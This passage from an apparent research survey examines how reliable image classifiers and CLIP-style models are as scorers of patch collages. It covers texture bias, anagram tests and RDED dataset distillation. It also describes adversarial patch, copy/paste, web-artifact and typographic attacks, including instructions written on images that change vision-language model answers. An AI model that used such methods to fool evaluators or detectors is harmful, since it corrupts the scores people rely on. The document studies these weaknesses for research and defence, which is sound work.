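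The pictures come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts how to make the current picture look more like a wolf and how to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant. The program puts the second prediction back into the original order, combines it with the first and updates the picture. Over many steps, the pieces come to form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

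A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. A model that ignored arrangement entirely would give both pictures the same label and never succeed. The table shows results for seven of the 86 networks.

| Model | Training | Pairs correct, out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 56 |
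| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 12 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Labelled images | 4 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Labelled images | 2 |

The best models approached human performance. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT in the table are the same size and have ImageNet accuracies of about 75 and 76 per cent, so accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to whether a model uses arrangement. BagNet's poor results suggest that models can't solve the task from the patterns that form at the seams.

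Distant parts of the picture seem important for the models that do well. DINOv2's score fell sharply when the researchers restricted a middle layer so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when each patch could draw only on patches further away.

Training on stylised pictures greatly raised networks' shape bias but improved their anagram scores little or not at all. One likely reason is that a network's shape bias rises when it responds less to texture, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. Someone who chose an evaluator for its high shape bias could therefore still get one that ignores how the pieces fit together.

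The pictures look like paintings in black on a grey background, so a network may score low partly because it handles paintings badly. The ResNet-50's score of 12 pairs therefore does not measure only its sensitivity to arrangement.

A high score on anagrams doesn't guarantee that a model will reject a nonsensical collage either. Each piece of an anagram has to suit two animals, so the model needs the arrangement to tell which one is shown. A crop of a beagle's face is recognizable by itself. A model may therefore use arrangement when the pieces are ambiguous and still rate four beagle faces in a square highly, which would fit with CLIP's good accuracy on shuffled photographs.

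### Image-text models

Models trained with text generally show less texture bias than ordinary classifiers, though still more than people do. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found a shape bias of about 60 per cent for a large version of CLIP on the cue-conflict images. Vision-language models choosing from a list of the 16 categories ranged from 53 to 74 per cent. These figures cover only models from 2024 or earlier and have the weaknesses of the cue-conflict test.

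Newer tests mostly give the same result. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in all three versions of OpenCLIP they tested, whereas the cue-conflict images showed that preference in only one version. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of ordinary vision encoders shifted them from texture towards shape on a set of small images.

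Gavrikov and colleagues also analysed the answer probabilities of three vision-language models and found that nearly all the probability went to a single answer. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers included both the shape and the texture on only 17.7 per cent of images. A picture that is half cat and half elephant can therefore get a confident answer with no sign of the conflict, which seriously limits the use of low confidence to spot bad collages.

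The wording of the prompt also affects shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for prompts that would shift the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, and moved it between 49 and 72 per cent with little change in accuracy. They chose the prompts using results on the same test images, so the range may be slightly exaggerated. It still suggests that anyone who uses such a model as an evaluator should keep the prompt constant when comparing scores.

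*SDCD* (2026) shuffled the patches of pictures and recorded how confidently vision-language models said that an object was present. Confidence in "yes" often rose when the object was absent and fell sharply when it was present. The paper attributes the false answers to reliance on local texture. Shuffling may instead have just made the models less able to tell the two cases apart, since both changes reduce the difference in confidence between them. Under either explanation, a collage could receive credit for something that none of its pieces shows.

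### Network textures and human textures

Even where a network relies on texture, it may not group textures as people do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as striped, scaly and woven. They used 12 convolutional networks to calculate Gram matrices for the pictures, then clustered the pictures into 47 groups by the similarity of those matrices.

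Knowing a picture's group gave at most about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about its human class, so the networks captured roughly half of the distinctions that people made. Deeper layers usually did better than early ones. Some of the missing half may be due to the sorting method, which had no access to the human labels, and some to overlap between the classes, since a surface can be both scaly and bumpy.

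Networks that scored well on Brain-Score, a set of tests of how closely a model resembles human and monkey vision in recognising objects, matched people no better than the others did. With only 12 networks, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that an evaluator chosen for its general resemblance to human vision will judge textures as people do.

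In the cue-conflict experiment, "texture" meant whatever a network's Gram matrices recorded. Two patches with similar Gram matrices may look different to a person, so a program that swaps one for the other could visibly change the picture while keeping the evaluator's score steady.

### Testing the evaluator in use

Published figures for texture bias are a poor substitute for testing the evaluator itself, because training, subject matter and even the prompt can change them so much. The researcher with the beagles could take ordinary beagle photographs, cut each into four pieces of 112 pixels and compare the "beagle" logit before and after shuffling them. Drawing the same seams on the intact photographs would show how much of any change comes from the seams. If the logit hardly moves, a high score for the grid is evidence that the pieces look like parts of beagles, but it gives almost no information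 about whether they look like a dog together.

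## Searching for the patches and collages that score highest

A program that can only place ready-made pieces on a photograph can still make a classifier choose almost any class. The clearest measurements come from research on attacks, where the researchers know what each photograph shows and so can count every change of class as an error.

### Placing textures on a photograph

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) covered small parts of a photograph with squares of texture until a classifier assigned the photograph to a chosen wrong class. The squares came from a dictionary the researchers built, with 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

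1. They took training photographs of a class and masked out the regions that mattered little to VGG19, a convolutional network.
2. They recorded the Gram matrices of the remaining regions in four of VGG19's layers.
3. They sorted these matrices into 30 clusters and took the centre of each.
4. For each centre, they started with random noise and adjusted it until its Gram matrices matched.

The textures are therefore synthetic, but the attack can't alter them. The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a small network learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. For each square, the network chooses one of the target class's 30 textures, where to cut a piece from it and where to put that piece. The reward rises with the classifier's probability for the target class. If one square isn't enough, a new network adds a second to the same picture, and so on up to ten. The search needs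 the classifier's probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

The team tried this on 1,000 photographs, with at most 50,000 queries to a ResNet-50 for each. In a simpler version, the program chose the size, position and colour of plain rectangles. These made the network assign the target class to 25.9 per cent of the photographs and covered 18 per cent of the image on average. Textured squares that each covered 4 per cent of the image succeeded on 99.7 per cent of the photographs. Together the squares covered 10 per cent of the image on average, so two or three were usually enough.

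A patch can hide evidence for the correct class or add evidence for another one. Plain colours mostly hide evidence, which is how Yang and colleagues explain the gap. When any wrong answer counted as a success, plain rectangles reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8 per cent to zero while covering only 5 per cent of the image. Someone searching for a high "beagle" score needs evidence for one particular class, so the choice of pieces matters far more.

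### Why shape training did not help

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on a network trained on stylised pictures, a method that had greatly raised shape bias in earlier work. The textured squares moved all 1,000 photographs to the target class, although a network that classifies by shape should resist them because they leave most of the object's outline intact. The squares covered 10.3 per cent of the image and took 9,229 queries on average, compared with 10.0 per cent and 8,643 for the ordinary ResNet-50.

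The paper doesn't explain this result, but there are at least three plausible reasons. First, shape bias describes which of two cues a network relies on more in a fixed set of pictures, while a search can keep changing the picture until it finds a texture that works. But if this were the only reason, the search should have needed many more queries or a larger area.

The textures may also contain small shapes. In the deepest layer used for the dictionary, a unit's receptive field is about 84 pixels wide, enough to include an eye or part of a wheel. A network that relies on local shape could respond to such parts even if it ignores surface pattern.

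Finally, the network may not have favoured shape strongly. It classified 73.7 per cent of the unaltered photographs correctly, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50. This suggests that its training also included ordinary photographs, which would have encouraged continued use of texture. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it doesn't support choosing an evaluator for its shape training if a program will search against it.

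### Pasting one photograph into another

Natural pictures make weaker patches than synthetic textures, but some work very well. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. A ResNet-50 had classified the original as a bee with 55 per cent confidence, and it classified the new picture as a fly with 97 per cent. The idea of using a traffic light came from coloured circles in synthetic patches that a gradient search had made for the same purpose. For each such attack, the researchers displayed the six of 50 photographs with the largest increase in confidence, so the examples are stronger than the typical result.

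Pasting has almost no effect without selection. In the same study, patches that covered a sixteenth of the image and were made from random pictures of the target class produced an average confidence of only 0.0024 in that class.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell automated the search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022). For each ImageNet class, they tried to get its photographs classified as each of the five classes that a ResNet-18 most often confused with it, which gave 5,000 pairs of classes. The program handled each pair as follows.

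1. It used gradients to make synthetic patches that pushed photographs towards the target class, and kept ten.
2. It compared these with 265,457 natural images and picked the 300 that produced the most similar features inside the ResNet-18. It skipped any image for which the target class was among the network's ten most likely answers.
3. It pasted each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random positions and kept the ten that most increased the target's probability.

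This left 50,000 patches, of which 3,451, or 6.9 per cent, worked at least half the time. Among the 5,000 patches that were the best for their pair, 963 did. The paper gives this as 19.5 per cent, but it is 19.3 per cent. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the same counts from the same experiment, so the later paper is not an independent replication.

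Choosing the best of ten thus nearly tripled the success rate. This understates the effect of selection, because the 50,000 patches had already been selected in two earlier rounds. In a separate test on 100 pairs, the final patches worked better when the program screened more candidates.

The counts also show that the ten patches for each pair tended to succeed or fail together. If each patch had an independent 6.9 per cent chance of working, about 51 per cent of pairs would have at least one that worked. Only 19.3 per cent did, and those pairs had an average of 3.6 successful patches each. Picking the best of ten therefore succeeded about as often as picking the best of three independent patches would have. Success seems to depend heavily on the pair of classes, and a larger library of patches may not help much with a difficult pair.

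Some of the measured success may be luck. The program apparently used the same 50 photographs to choose the patches and to measure how well they worked, and a patch chosen this way will usually do somewhat worse on new photographs.

It is also debatable how many of the successes were errors. In a control experiment, the researchers cut patches from the centres of target-class pictures and screened them just as strictly. Of these patches, 10.4 per cent worked at least half the time, compared with 6.9 per cent for the other natural images. A classifier is not clearly wrong to name the target class when the picture contains a piece of it. The filter was meant to exclude such pieces, but it missed some close relatives, such as patches of African elephants that made the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants.

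The attack rarely worked between unrelated classes. The researchers tried to make the classifier mistake ten classes of clothing for ten classes of traffic-related objects, and only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time. But for 87 of the 100 pairs of classes, at least one patch worked on at least one photograph, so someone who needs only one high-scoring picture can use a patch that fails on nearly everything else.

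### Collages made for art

The collage program by Mirowski and colleagues solves the same kind of problem, though without a hostile purpose. It starts with pieces in random positions and colours and searches for a higher CLIP score. It can move, rotate, recolour, resize, squeeze and shear the pieces.

The program makes these changes by gradient ascent. One limitation of this method for collages is that no gradient passes through a piece completely hidden behind another, so the program makes overlapping pieces partly transparent, with adjustable weights that control which one shows most. Transparency also lets it create mixtures that appear in none of the original photographs, giving it more freedom than a program that places only opaque pieces.

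The other limitation is that a gradient can show how to move a leaf but not whether to replace it with a different leaf. To allow replacements, the program can work on two to ten collages at once. After every 100 gradient steps, it compares the scores of two collages and overwrites the worse one with a copy of the better one. It then changes the copy at random, sometimes by swapping one piece for another.

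The results include bulls made of leaves, faces made of fruit and ballet dancers made of animals. People can recognise many of them, so at least part of the increase in score reflects a real likeness. By contrast, the traffic light on the bee looks nothing like a fly. But the artists chose the pieces and could stop the program to adjust the arrangement by hand, and nobody measured how closely CLIP's scores matched human judgements of likeness. The pictures show that a search of this kind can produce good collages, but not how much of a winning score is inflation.

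### How the search methods compare

Yang and colleagues compared their reinforcement learning method with a random search that proposes changes and tends to keep those that raise the score. They ran both methods with the same two kinds of pieces, which separates the effect of the method from that of the pieces. The table shows the results on the ResNet-50.

| Search | Pieces | Photographs moved to the target class | Image covered | Average queries |
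|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain colours | 24.8% | 70% | 50,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Plain colours | 25.9% | 18% | 28,361 |
| Random | Textures | 99.8% | 11% | 14,345 |
| Reinforcement learning | Textures | 99.7% | 10% | 8,643 |

With textures, the better method used 40 per cent fewer queries but succeeded on no more photographs. Using textures instead of plain colours as the pieces raised the success rate about fourfold under either method. The choice of pieces therefore seems a more useful guide than the choice of method to how far a search could have pushed a score.

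Both methods tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. If a 45-pixel square can go anywhere in a 224-pixel image and can come from anywhere in 30 textures the same size as the image, there are about 31 billion choices for the first square alone. A few thousand queries can be enough because so many of those choices work.

Gradient search uses the evaluator's weights to work out how to change each pixel. Yang and colleagues used it against VGG19 to make one patch for each class. The patches covered 9 per cent of the image and moved 98.2 per cent of photographs to the target class, without a new search for each photograph. On the four other networks they tested, the same patches moved at most 1.7 per cent, so the search had evidently exploited details specific to VGG19.

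Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage of their texture dictionary, which also came from VGG19 but worked on all four other networks. The comparison is not quite fair, because the program searched for new textures and positions against each of those networks, while the gradient-made patches stayed the same. A fairer test would choose the textured squares on one network and score the finished pictures on another.

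Evolutionary search suits collages well because it needs only scores and can swap one piece for another. Nobody seems to have run one on this task, so its query count is hard to compare. Evolving the patterned pictures that fooled AlexNet took thousands of queries per class, but those searches had to produce a whole image.

A search can also work without scores. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that receives only a model's written answers. It blacks out one region of a picture at a time and uses CLIP's text encoder to measure how much the answer changes. It then fills the most sensitive regions with noise, tries many small random changes to the noise, and shifts the noise in the average direction of the changes that helped. Unlike a collage program, this attack creates its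 own content. It ranks regions without testing how they interact, because testing combinations would take too many queries. A collage program that ranks patches one at a time makes the same simplification.

### Why clean pieces are not automatically safe

In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) based a defence on the assumption that pieces of real photographs can't mislead a classifier much, because they contain no noise designed to do so. Their method, image quilting, rebuilds every incoming picture from a database of a million clean patches, each five pixels square. For each part of the picture, it finds the most similar patches in the database, uses one of them, and joins it to its neighbours along the least visible cuts. The classifier then receives only pixels that the attacker has not altered.

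The defence worked well against attackers who did not know about it. A ResNet-50 trained on quilted pictures correctly classified 70 per cent of photographs before any attack, and 64 to 66 per cent after four kinds of attack designed for an ordinary ResNet-50. When the attackers could use the retrained network but still did not know about the quilting step, accuracy fell to 31 to 40 per cent.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Quilting blocks ordinary gradient attacks because picking a patch from a database is not a smooth operation. The new attack runs the quilting as usual, then calculates the gradient as if quilting had left the picture unchanged, averaging over many runs because the choice of patches is random. This kind of attack got past all five transformations that Guo and colleagues had tested, and accuracy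 fell to zero for the strongest of them. The paper notes that the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

In this case, the attacker's noise affects only which clean patches the algorithm picks and never reaches the classifier. The errors must therefore come from the choice and arrangement of those patches, so a score can be untrustworthy even when every patch is clean.

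The result probably exaggerates the danger for grids of large crops. Quilting a 224-pixel picture takes at least 2,000 patches, each chosen from a database of a million, which allows far finer control over the image than choosing four beagle crops from a pool of 100. The copy/paste experiments are a closer comparison, and in those most natural patches failed even after heavy selection.

### Text and logos in vision-language models

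Captions on web images often repeat the words visible in the picture, which gives models trained on them another weakness that a search can find. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) collected 87,000 logos, symbols and scraps of text from a web dataset. They removed any text that exactly matched a class name, then pasted each item at random positions into ten images per class. They kept the items that most often changed the model's prediction to the target class and searched for the best position for each.

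Some of the highest-scoring items make sense to a person. The search found "senors" for the class "senior", "J^P^N" for "Japan", and brown logos for "brown hair". The success rate reached 90 per cent for some combinations of model and type of item, and nearly 100 per cent when the researchers combined text with graphics. Text worked best and graphics alone worked worst. Each item took up about a tenth of the image.

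These figures are more reliable than the copy/paste results for two reasons. Qraitem and colleagues measured success on images that the search had not used, so luck in the selection could not raise the result. They also blanked out the area under each item and counted only images that the model still classified correctly, so an item could not succeed just by hiding the object. But some of their tasks had only two classes, such as smiling or not smiling, and an answer is much easier to change when there is only one alternative than when there are 999.

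In a task with two classes, trying 87,000 items on ten images takes 870,000 queries, but the highest-scoring items then work on new images without further search.

Items chosen on one model also work on others, keeping up to 90 per cent of their effectiveness, with the largest losses on SigLIP, which has a different training objective. This contrasts sharply with the gradient-made patches from VGG19, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. The items probably transfer because models trained on similar web data learn similar associations between logos, words and classes. If so, a second model of this kind may give the same undeserved high score, so its agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

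Newer models still have the weakness, although the 2026 tests mostly use fixed text instead of a search. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 per cent. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), researchers asked models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 whether pictures were real or fake. Writing an instruction on a picture changed more answers than random text of the same length and appearance, so the models were responding to the text's meaning. In one set of tests, the success rate of a small logo ranged from about 1.5 to 75 per cent, depending on the conditions.

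A collage program could exploit this weakness without anyone intending it. If one photograph in a library of beagle pictures includes a dog-show banner with the breed's name, a crop of the banner may raise the CLIP score for "a beagle" more than another crop of the dog would. The program would then keep the banner crop, even though it shows no beagle.

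## A worked case in which a model picks patches for a training set

Nobody measures the quality of a collage program's output, so the program can keep a crop of a dog-show banner without anyone noticing. Researchers do measure quality in dataset distillation, the task of making a very small training set that trains a model nearly as well as a large one, such as ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in place of its 1.2 million photographs. They want such sets so that they can use less compute when they train many models, for example to compare architectures.

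The target quantity is the accuracy of a student, a new model trained on the small set and tested on ordinary photographs. Some methods use a frozen classifier's score as a proxy estimate to choose what goes in the set, and anyone can then check the choices by training a student. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, Li and colleagues needed about 5 seconds to assemble a set with ten images per class and 89 seconds to train a student on it and test that student.

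RDED, the method by Sun and colleagues that joins high-scoring crops, is especially relevant because its training images are chimeric inputs.

### From usable information to a score for one crop

Sun and colleagues start from a formula for usable information:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the images, $Y$ is their labels and $V$ is the permitted family of observers. Each term is the average negative log probability that the best observer in $V$ gives to the correct label. The observer predicts the label without the image in $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing)$ and with it in $H_V(Y \mid X)$.

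With ten equally common classes, guessing without seeing the image gives each label a probability of 0.1, so $H_V(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If the best observer gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every image, $H_V(Y \mid X)$ is 0.1 nats, and the usable information is 2.2 nats.

The paper calls the term that doesn't involve images "diversity" and treats a low value of the other term as "realism". But if every image has one fixed label, the diversity term depends only on how often each label occurs, so ten copies of one beagle photograph would have the same diversity value as photographs of ten different beagles. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that labels contain much less information than images, and pursue diversity indirectly by trying to preserve as much of the original dataset's content as possible.

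That leaves realism, which is reduced to a score for each crop. The score is the logarithm of the probability that one pretrained classifier, the observer, gives to the photograph's original label. It can be at most 0, and it does not reward a crop for differing from the other crops in the set.

The paper counts information as usable if any member of the permitted family can use it. The observer belongs to that family, so it can hardly be wrong about what is usable. Its score is a proxy estimate only of how much a new student will learn from the crop, since a crop can be very easy to recognise and still teach a student little.

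### How RDED builds the images

For ImageNet with ten images per class, the program does the following for each class.

1. It draws 300 photographs at random. This is the candidate pool.
2. It takes five random crops from each photograph, scores all 1,500, and keeps the best-scoring crop from each photograph.
3. It ranks the 300 remaining crops by score and keeps the top 40.
4. It draws four of these at random, without replacement, and joins them in a two-by-two grid of 224 by 224 pixels. It repeats this until it has ten grids.
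5. It takes random crops of each finished grid and records the observer's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. These are soft labels, in contrast to a hard label, which names one class.

A student then learns to reproduce the soft labels.

Selection by score happens only in steps 2 and 3 and applies to single crops. The observer processes the finished grids only to label them, and the program never discards or rearranges a grid because of the result. The program doesn't search through the huge number of ways to arrange 40 crops in ten grids, so it can't favour a grid whose seams happen to raise the score, and any inflation comes from the choice of crops.

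### What the score adds to the student's accuracy

A ResNet-18 student trained on RDED's ten images per class reached 42 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 21 per cent for SRe²L, the best earlier method. SRe²L, which adjusts the pixels of synthetic images step by step, took six hours, while RDED took seven minutes on one graphics card. A ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet reaches about 70 per cent.

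Sun and colleagues also added the steps one at a time and trained a student after each. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ImageNet and two of its subsets.

| | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting images | 30.6 | 8.2 | 3.2 |
| With the best crop of each photograph | 34.5 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| With the best crops of each class | 39.6 | 15.0 | 7.2 |
| With four crops joined in each image | 49.9 | 24.1 | 15.2 |
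| With soft labels | 54.3 | 35.9 | 42.1 |

The two selection steps more than doubled accuracy on full ImageNet but added only 4 percentage points, while soft labels added 27. Soft labels added much less with ten classes, perhaps because they had fewer similar classes to distinguish. Each step's contribution may depend on the order of the steps, since every row builds on the one above.

Another test showed that the proxy estimate was useful here, despite any errors it contained. The test replaced the ranking within each class with random choice and kept the rest of the method. Choosing crops at random gave 37.9 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 42.0 per cent for choosing them by score. The score also beat random choice on the five other datasets, by between 1 and 9 points.

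### Why a larger pool made the training set worse

The most interesting ablation for proxy estimates varied the number of photographs in the candidate pool while keeping 40 crops per class. Accuracy was poor with a pool of 40, peaked near 300, and declined as the pool grew further.

With 40 photographs, the program keeps the crop from every one, which Sun and colleagues describe as plain random sampling. But their published algorithm would still choose the best of five crops from each photograph. They call the loss of accuracy at this size catastrophic, which is hard to reconcile with the 4-point loss from random choice in their other test.

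The decline beyond 300 has the same general shape as the overoptimization curves for reward models. Sun and colleagues attribute it to lost diversity. In a larger pool, the top 40 crops may all show the class in the same easy way, such as a beagle's face from the front. The observer could be right about every crop, and the student would still learn too little about beagles lying down or facing away.

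Selecting for the observer's errors could also cause a decline, because a larger pool is more likely to contain crops that the observer overrates. The observer had also trained on the photographs it was scoring, so it may be confident about some crops because it has memorised them.

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary observer error is not enough to cause the decline. ImageNet has about 1,200 photographs per class, so enlarging the pool from 300 to the whole class narrows the selection from the top 13 per cent of crops to the top 3 per cent. If true values and errors are normally distributed with equal spreads, this raises average inflation from about 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations of the error, but it raises the average true value just as much, so the set should keep improving. For error to cause the decline, the observer would have to make larger errors on bad crops than on good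 ones, and nobody has tested whether it does.

Diversity can be lost even if every score is exactly right, and there is a little direct evidence for this problem. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, Sun and colleagues got 37.9 per cent accuracy by choosing from different clusters of similar pictures and 35.8 per cent by choosing the highest scores. On ImageNet, however, choosing by cluster was hardly better than choosing at random, so variety alone does not make a good set.

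Sun and colleagues' tests with different observers don't decide between the explanations. A ResNet-18 student reached 42.3 per cent with a ResNet-18 observer, 31.0 per cent with EfficientNet-B0, which is the more accurate classifier, and 17.2 per cent with a small Swin transformer. The observer supplies the soft labels as well as the scores, so either the crops or the labels could have caused the differences.

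An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by having one observer choose crops from pools of several sizes and a fixed second model label them.

- If observer error causes the decline, the second model should rate the chosen crops less and less highly, relative to the first observer, as the pool grows. People checking the crops should also find more that do not show the object.
- If lost diversity causes it, the crops should remain good individually but become more alike. Forcing the program to take its 40 crops from 40 different clusters should then remove most of the decline.
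- To test for memorisation, researchers could train two observers on separate halves of the photographs and have each score only the half it had not seen.

The similarity of the crops is easy to measure. Xiao and He (2024) did this for other distilled sets in *Are Large-scale Soft Labels Necessary for Large-scale Dataset Distillation?* by comparing the internal features that a ResNet-18 computes for images of the same class. The average similarity was 0.84 for SRe²L's images and 0.70 for real photographs, where 1 would mean identical features. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for RDED at different pool sizes. Features from a model other than the observer would be better, because the observer chose the crops and may compute similar features for two that look different to a person.

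*FocusDD* includes part of the proposed experiment, since it chooses regions with a vision transformer and labels them with a different model. Replacing the transformer with another changed a ResNet-18 student's accuracy by less than 1 point at every training set size. Errors specific to one selector therefore seem to have had little effect. However, the two transformers may share errors, and the test did not vary the size of the pool.

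### The same training recipe for every method

The student's accuracy also depends on how researchers train it. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods: five that optimise pixels, two that generate images with diffusion models, and RDED. On ImageNet with ten images per class, the accuracies reported in the methods' original papers ranged from 21.3 to 48.6 per cent, a gap of 27.3 points. When Zhong and colleagues trained the same kind of student on every set with one recipe, accuracy ranged from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, a gap of 6.7 points.

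Much of the original gap came from the batch size, the number of images a student processes before each update of its weights. SRe²L used 1,024, while the new recipe used 50. In a simplified recipe, the smaller batch raised accuracy by about 9 points for SRe²L's images and 10 for RDED's. The complete recipe raised SRe²L's accuracy from its published 21.3 per cent to 40.2, and RDED's from 42.0 to 46.3.

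For SRe²L, changing the recipe had more than four times the effect that choosing crops by score had in RDED's own test. Anyone who claims that a score predicts the student's accuracy therefore has to state which recipe the student will use.

Zhong and colleagues also trained students on photographs chosen at random, with soft labels from the same kind of teacher. At ten images per class on ImageNet, the students reached 45.8 per cent, which would have placed them fourth among the eight methods. They state that random images beat every method on four of the six datasets, but their tables support this only for larger training sets. Random images come first in 10 of the 24 combinations of dataset and training-set size, and never with one image per class.

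The next table compares RDED with random images at ten images per class. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, CIFAR-100 has tiny pictures in 100 classes, and ImageWoof contains ten dog breeds. All figures are percentage accuracies.

| | Random, hard labels | RDED, hard labels | Random, soft labels | RDED, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.5 | 22.8 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
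| CIFAR-100 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 50.5 | 44.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.1 | 10.6 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
| ImageNette | 43.7 | 34.6 | 64.5 | 63.8 |
| ImageWoof | 23.2 | 21.1 | 36.5 | 46.5 |
| ImageNet | 6.1 | 12.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 |

Across all sizes, RDED beats random images in 15 of 24 combinations with hard labels and in 12 of 24 with soft labels. The dataset matters at least as much as the kind of label. With hard labels, RDED doubles the accuracy of random images on ImageNet but falls 9 points short of them on ImageNette. Zhong and colleagues suggest that RDED's images are too simple for ImageNette, whose classes are easy to tell apart. For similar classes such as dog breeds, they argue that random images are often ambiguous and that clear, typical ones help the student more. This argument fits the soft-label results better than the hard-label results, where RDED does slightly worse than random images on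 ImageWoof.

These results can be consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that the score beats random choice by 4 points on ImageNet, because the two papers use different random baselines. Sun and colleagues chose crops at random within their own method, then joined and relabelled them as usual, while Zhong and colleagues used whole photographs without cropping or joining them. High-scoring crops can be better than random crops in a grid and still be barely better than ordinary photographs. The training recipes also differed, and neither paper compared random crops with random photographs under the same recipe.

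Sun and colleagues also tried whole photographs, and reported 4.4 per cent accuracy for random ones on ImageNet. Zhong and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 6.1 per cent, with hard labels, so the earlier comparison probably gave soft labels only to RDED. If so, most of RDED's apparent advantage over random photographs came from the labels.

The CIFAR results are harder to reconcile. Zhong and colleagues say that RDED neither crops nor joins these small images, so the comparison would test almost nothing but choosing by score. With soft labels, RDED did worse than random images in seven of eight CIFAR combinations. Sun and colleagues had found that choosing by score was slightly better than choosing at random on both CIFAR datasets, though their ablation included a cropping step. Perhaps whether choosing by score helps or hurts on CIFAR depends on the recipe.

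RDED also does worse against random photographs as the training set grows. On ImageNet with soft labels, it is 2.4 points ahead with one image per class and 2.9 points behind with 50. Zhong and colleagues attribute its weaker results on larger sets to limited diversity, but cropping and shrinking the photographs may be a larger cause. With 50 images per class, RDED keeps 200 of the 300 crops in each class's original pool, so the ranking discards only a third of them and can't remove much variety.

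### How much the student learns from the labels

Relabelling raises a more basic objection, which is that the observer learned from all of ImageNet and its soft labels pass some of that knowledge to the student. A soft label might give a crop probabilities of 0.7 for "beagle", 0.2 for "basset hound" and 0.1 for "foxhound". The student learns from this which breeds look alike, which the observer learned from thousands of photographs outside the small set.

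Abbasi, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Augmented Coreset Expansion for Scalable Dataset Distillation*, therefore describe RDED as a form of knowledge distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher. The 42 per cent is the student's measured accuracy, but it reflects the combined effect of the images and the teacher's labels. Students trained on RDED's images with hard labels reached 15.2 per cent in Sun and colleagues' test and 12.4 per cent in Zhong and colleagues'.

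The labels can also take up far more space than the images, because the student receives new crops each time it goes through the set, and every crop has its own list of 1,000 probabilities. Xiao and He found that the stored labels for distilled versions of ImageNet took up more than 30 times as much space as the images. For a set with 200 images per class, the labels took up 113 gigabytes. By making the images more varied and discarding most of the labels at random, they reduced this to 2.8 gigabytes and slightly improved accuracy.

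Changing the teachers can change accuracy even when the images stay the same. Zhong and colleagues combined the labels of four networks for ImageNet, which raised accuracy from 7.6 to 15.6 per cent with one RDED image per class but lowered it from 58.9 to 56.4 per cent with 50.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. Someone who already has the teacher and wants to train many students quickly has no reason to avoid soft labels. But using the student's accuracy to show that the observer chose informative crops requires a comparison in which other images get labels of the same quality. In that comparison, on ImageNet at ten images per class, RDED beats random photographs by half a point and random crops by 4 points.

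Relabelling with the same model also means that the labels can't correct the choice of crops. If the observer misclassifies a banner as a beagle, it can select the crop for that reason and then label it "beagle" with high confidence. The student then trains on a badly chosen crop with a wrong label. If a second model did the labelling, its soft labels would at least sometimes differ from the observer's prediction.

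### Later ways of choosing patches

Several groups still build training images from real patches but have changed how they choose them. Abbasi and colleagues used RDED's selection but conceded that taking the crops with the lowest loss does not ensure diversity, so they used a diffusion model to enlarge each crop and produce several versions of it. With one image per class on ImageNette, this raised accuracy from RDED's 35.8 per cent to 51.4 per cent. However, the student needs the diffusion model during training, so its accuracy also depends on another large model's knowledge.

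*FocusDD*, from January 2025, scores a photograph by adding the transformer's highest probability for any class to 30 times the attention on the most attended region. A photograph can therefore score well even if the transformer is confident about the wrong class. Each finished image combines three of these regions with a small copy of a whole photograph that the program did not use for regions.

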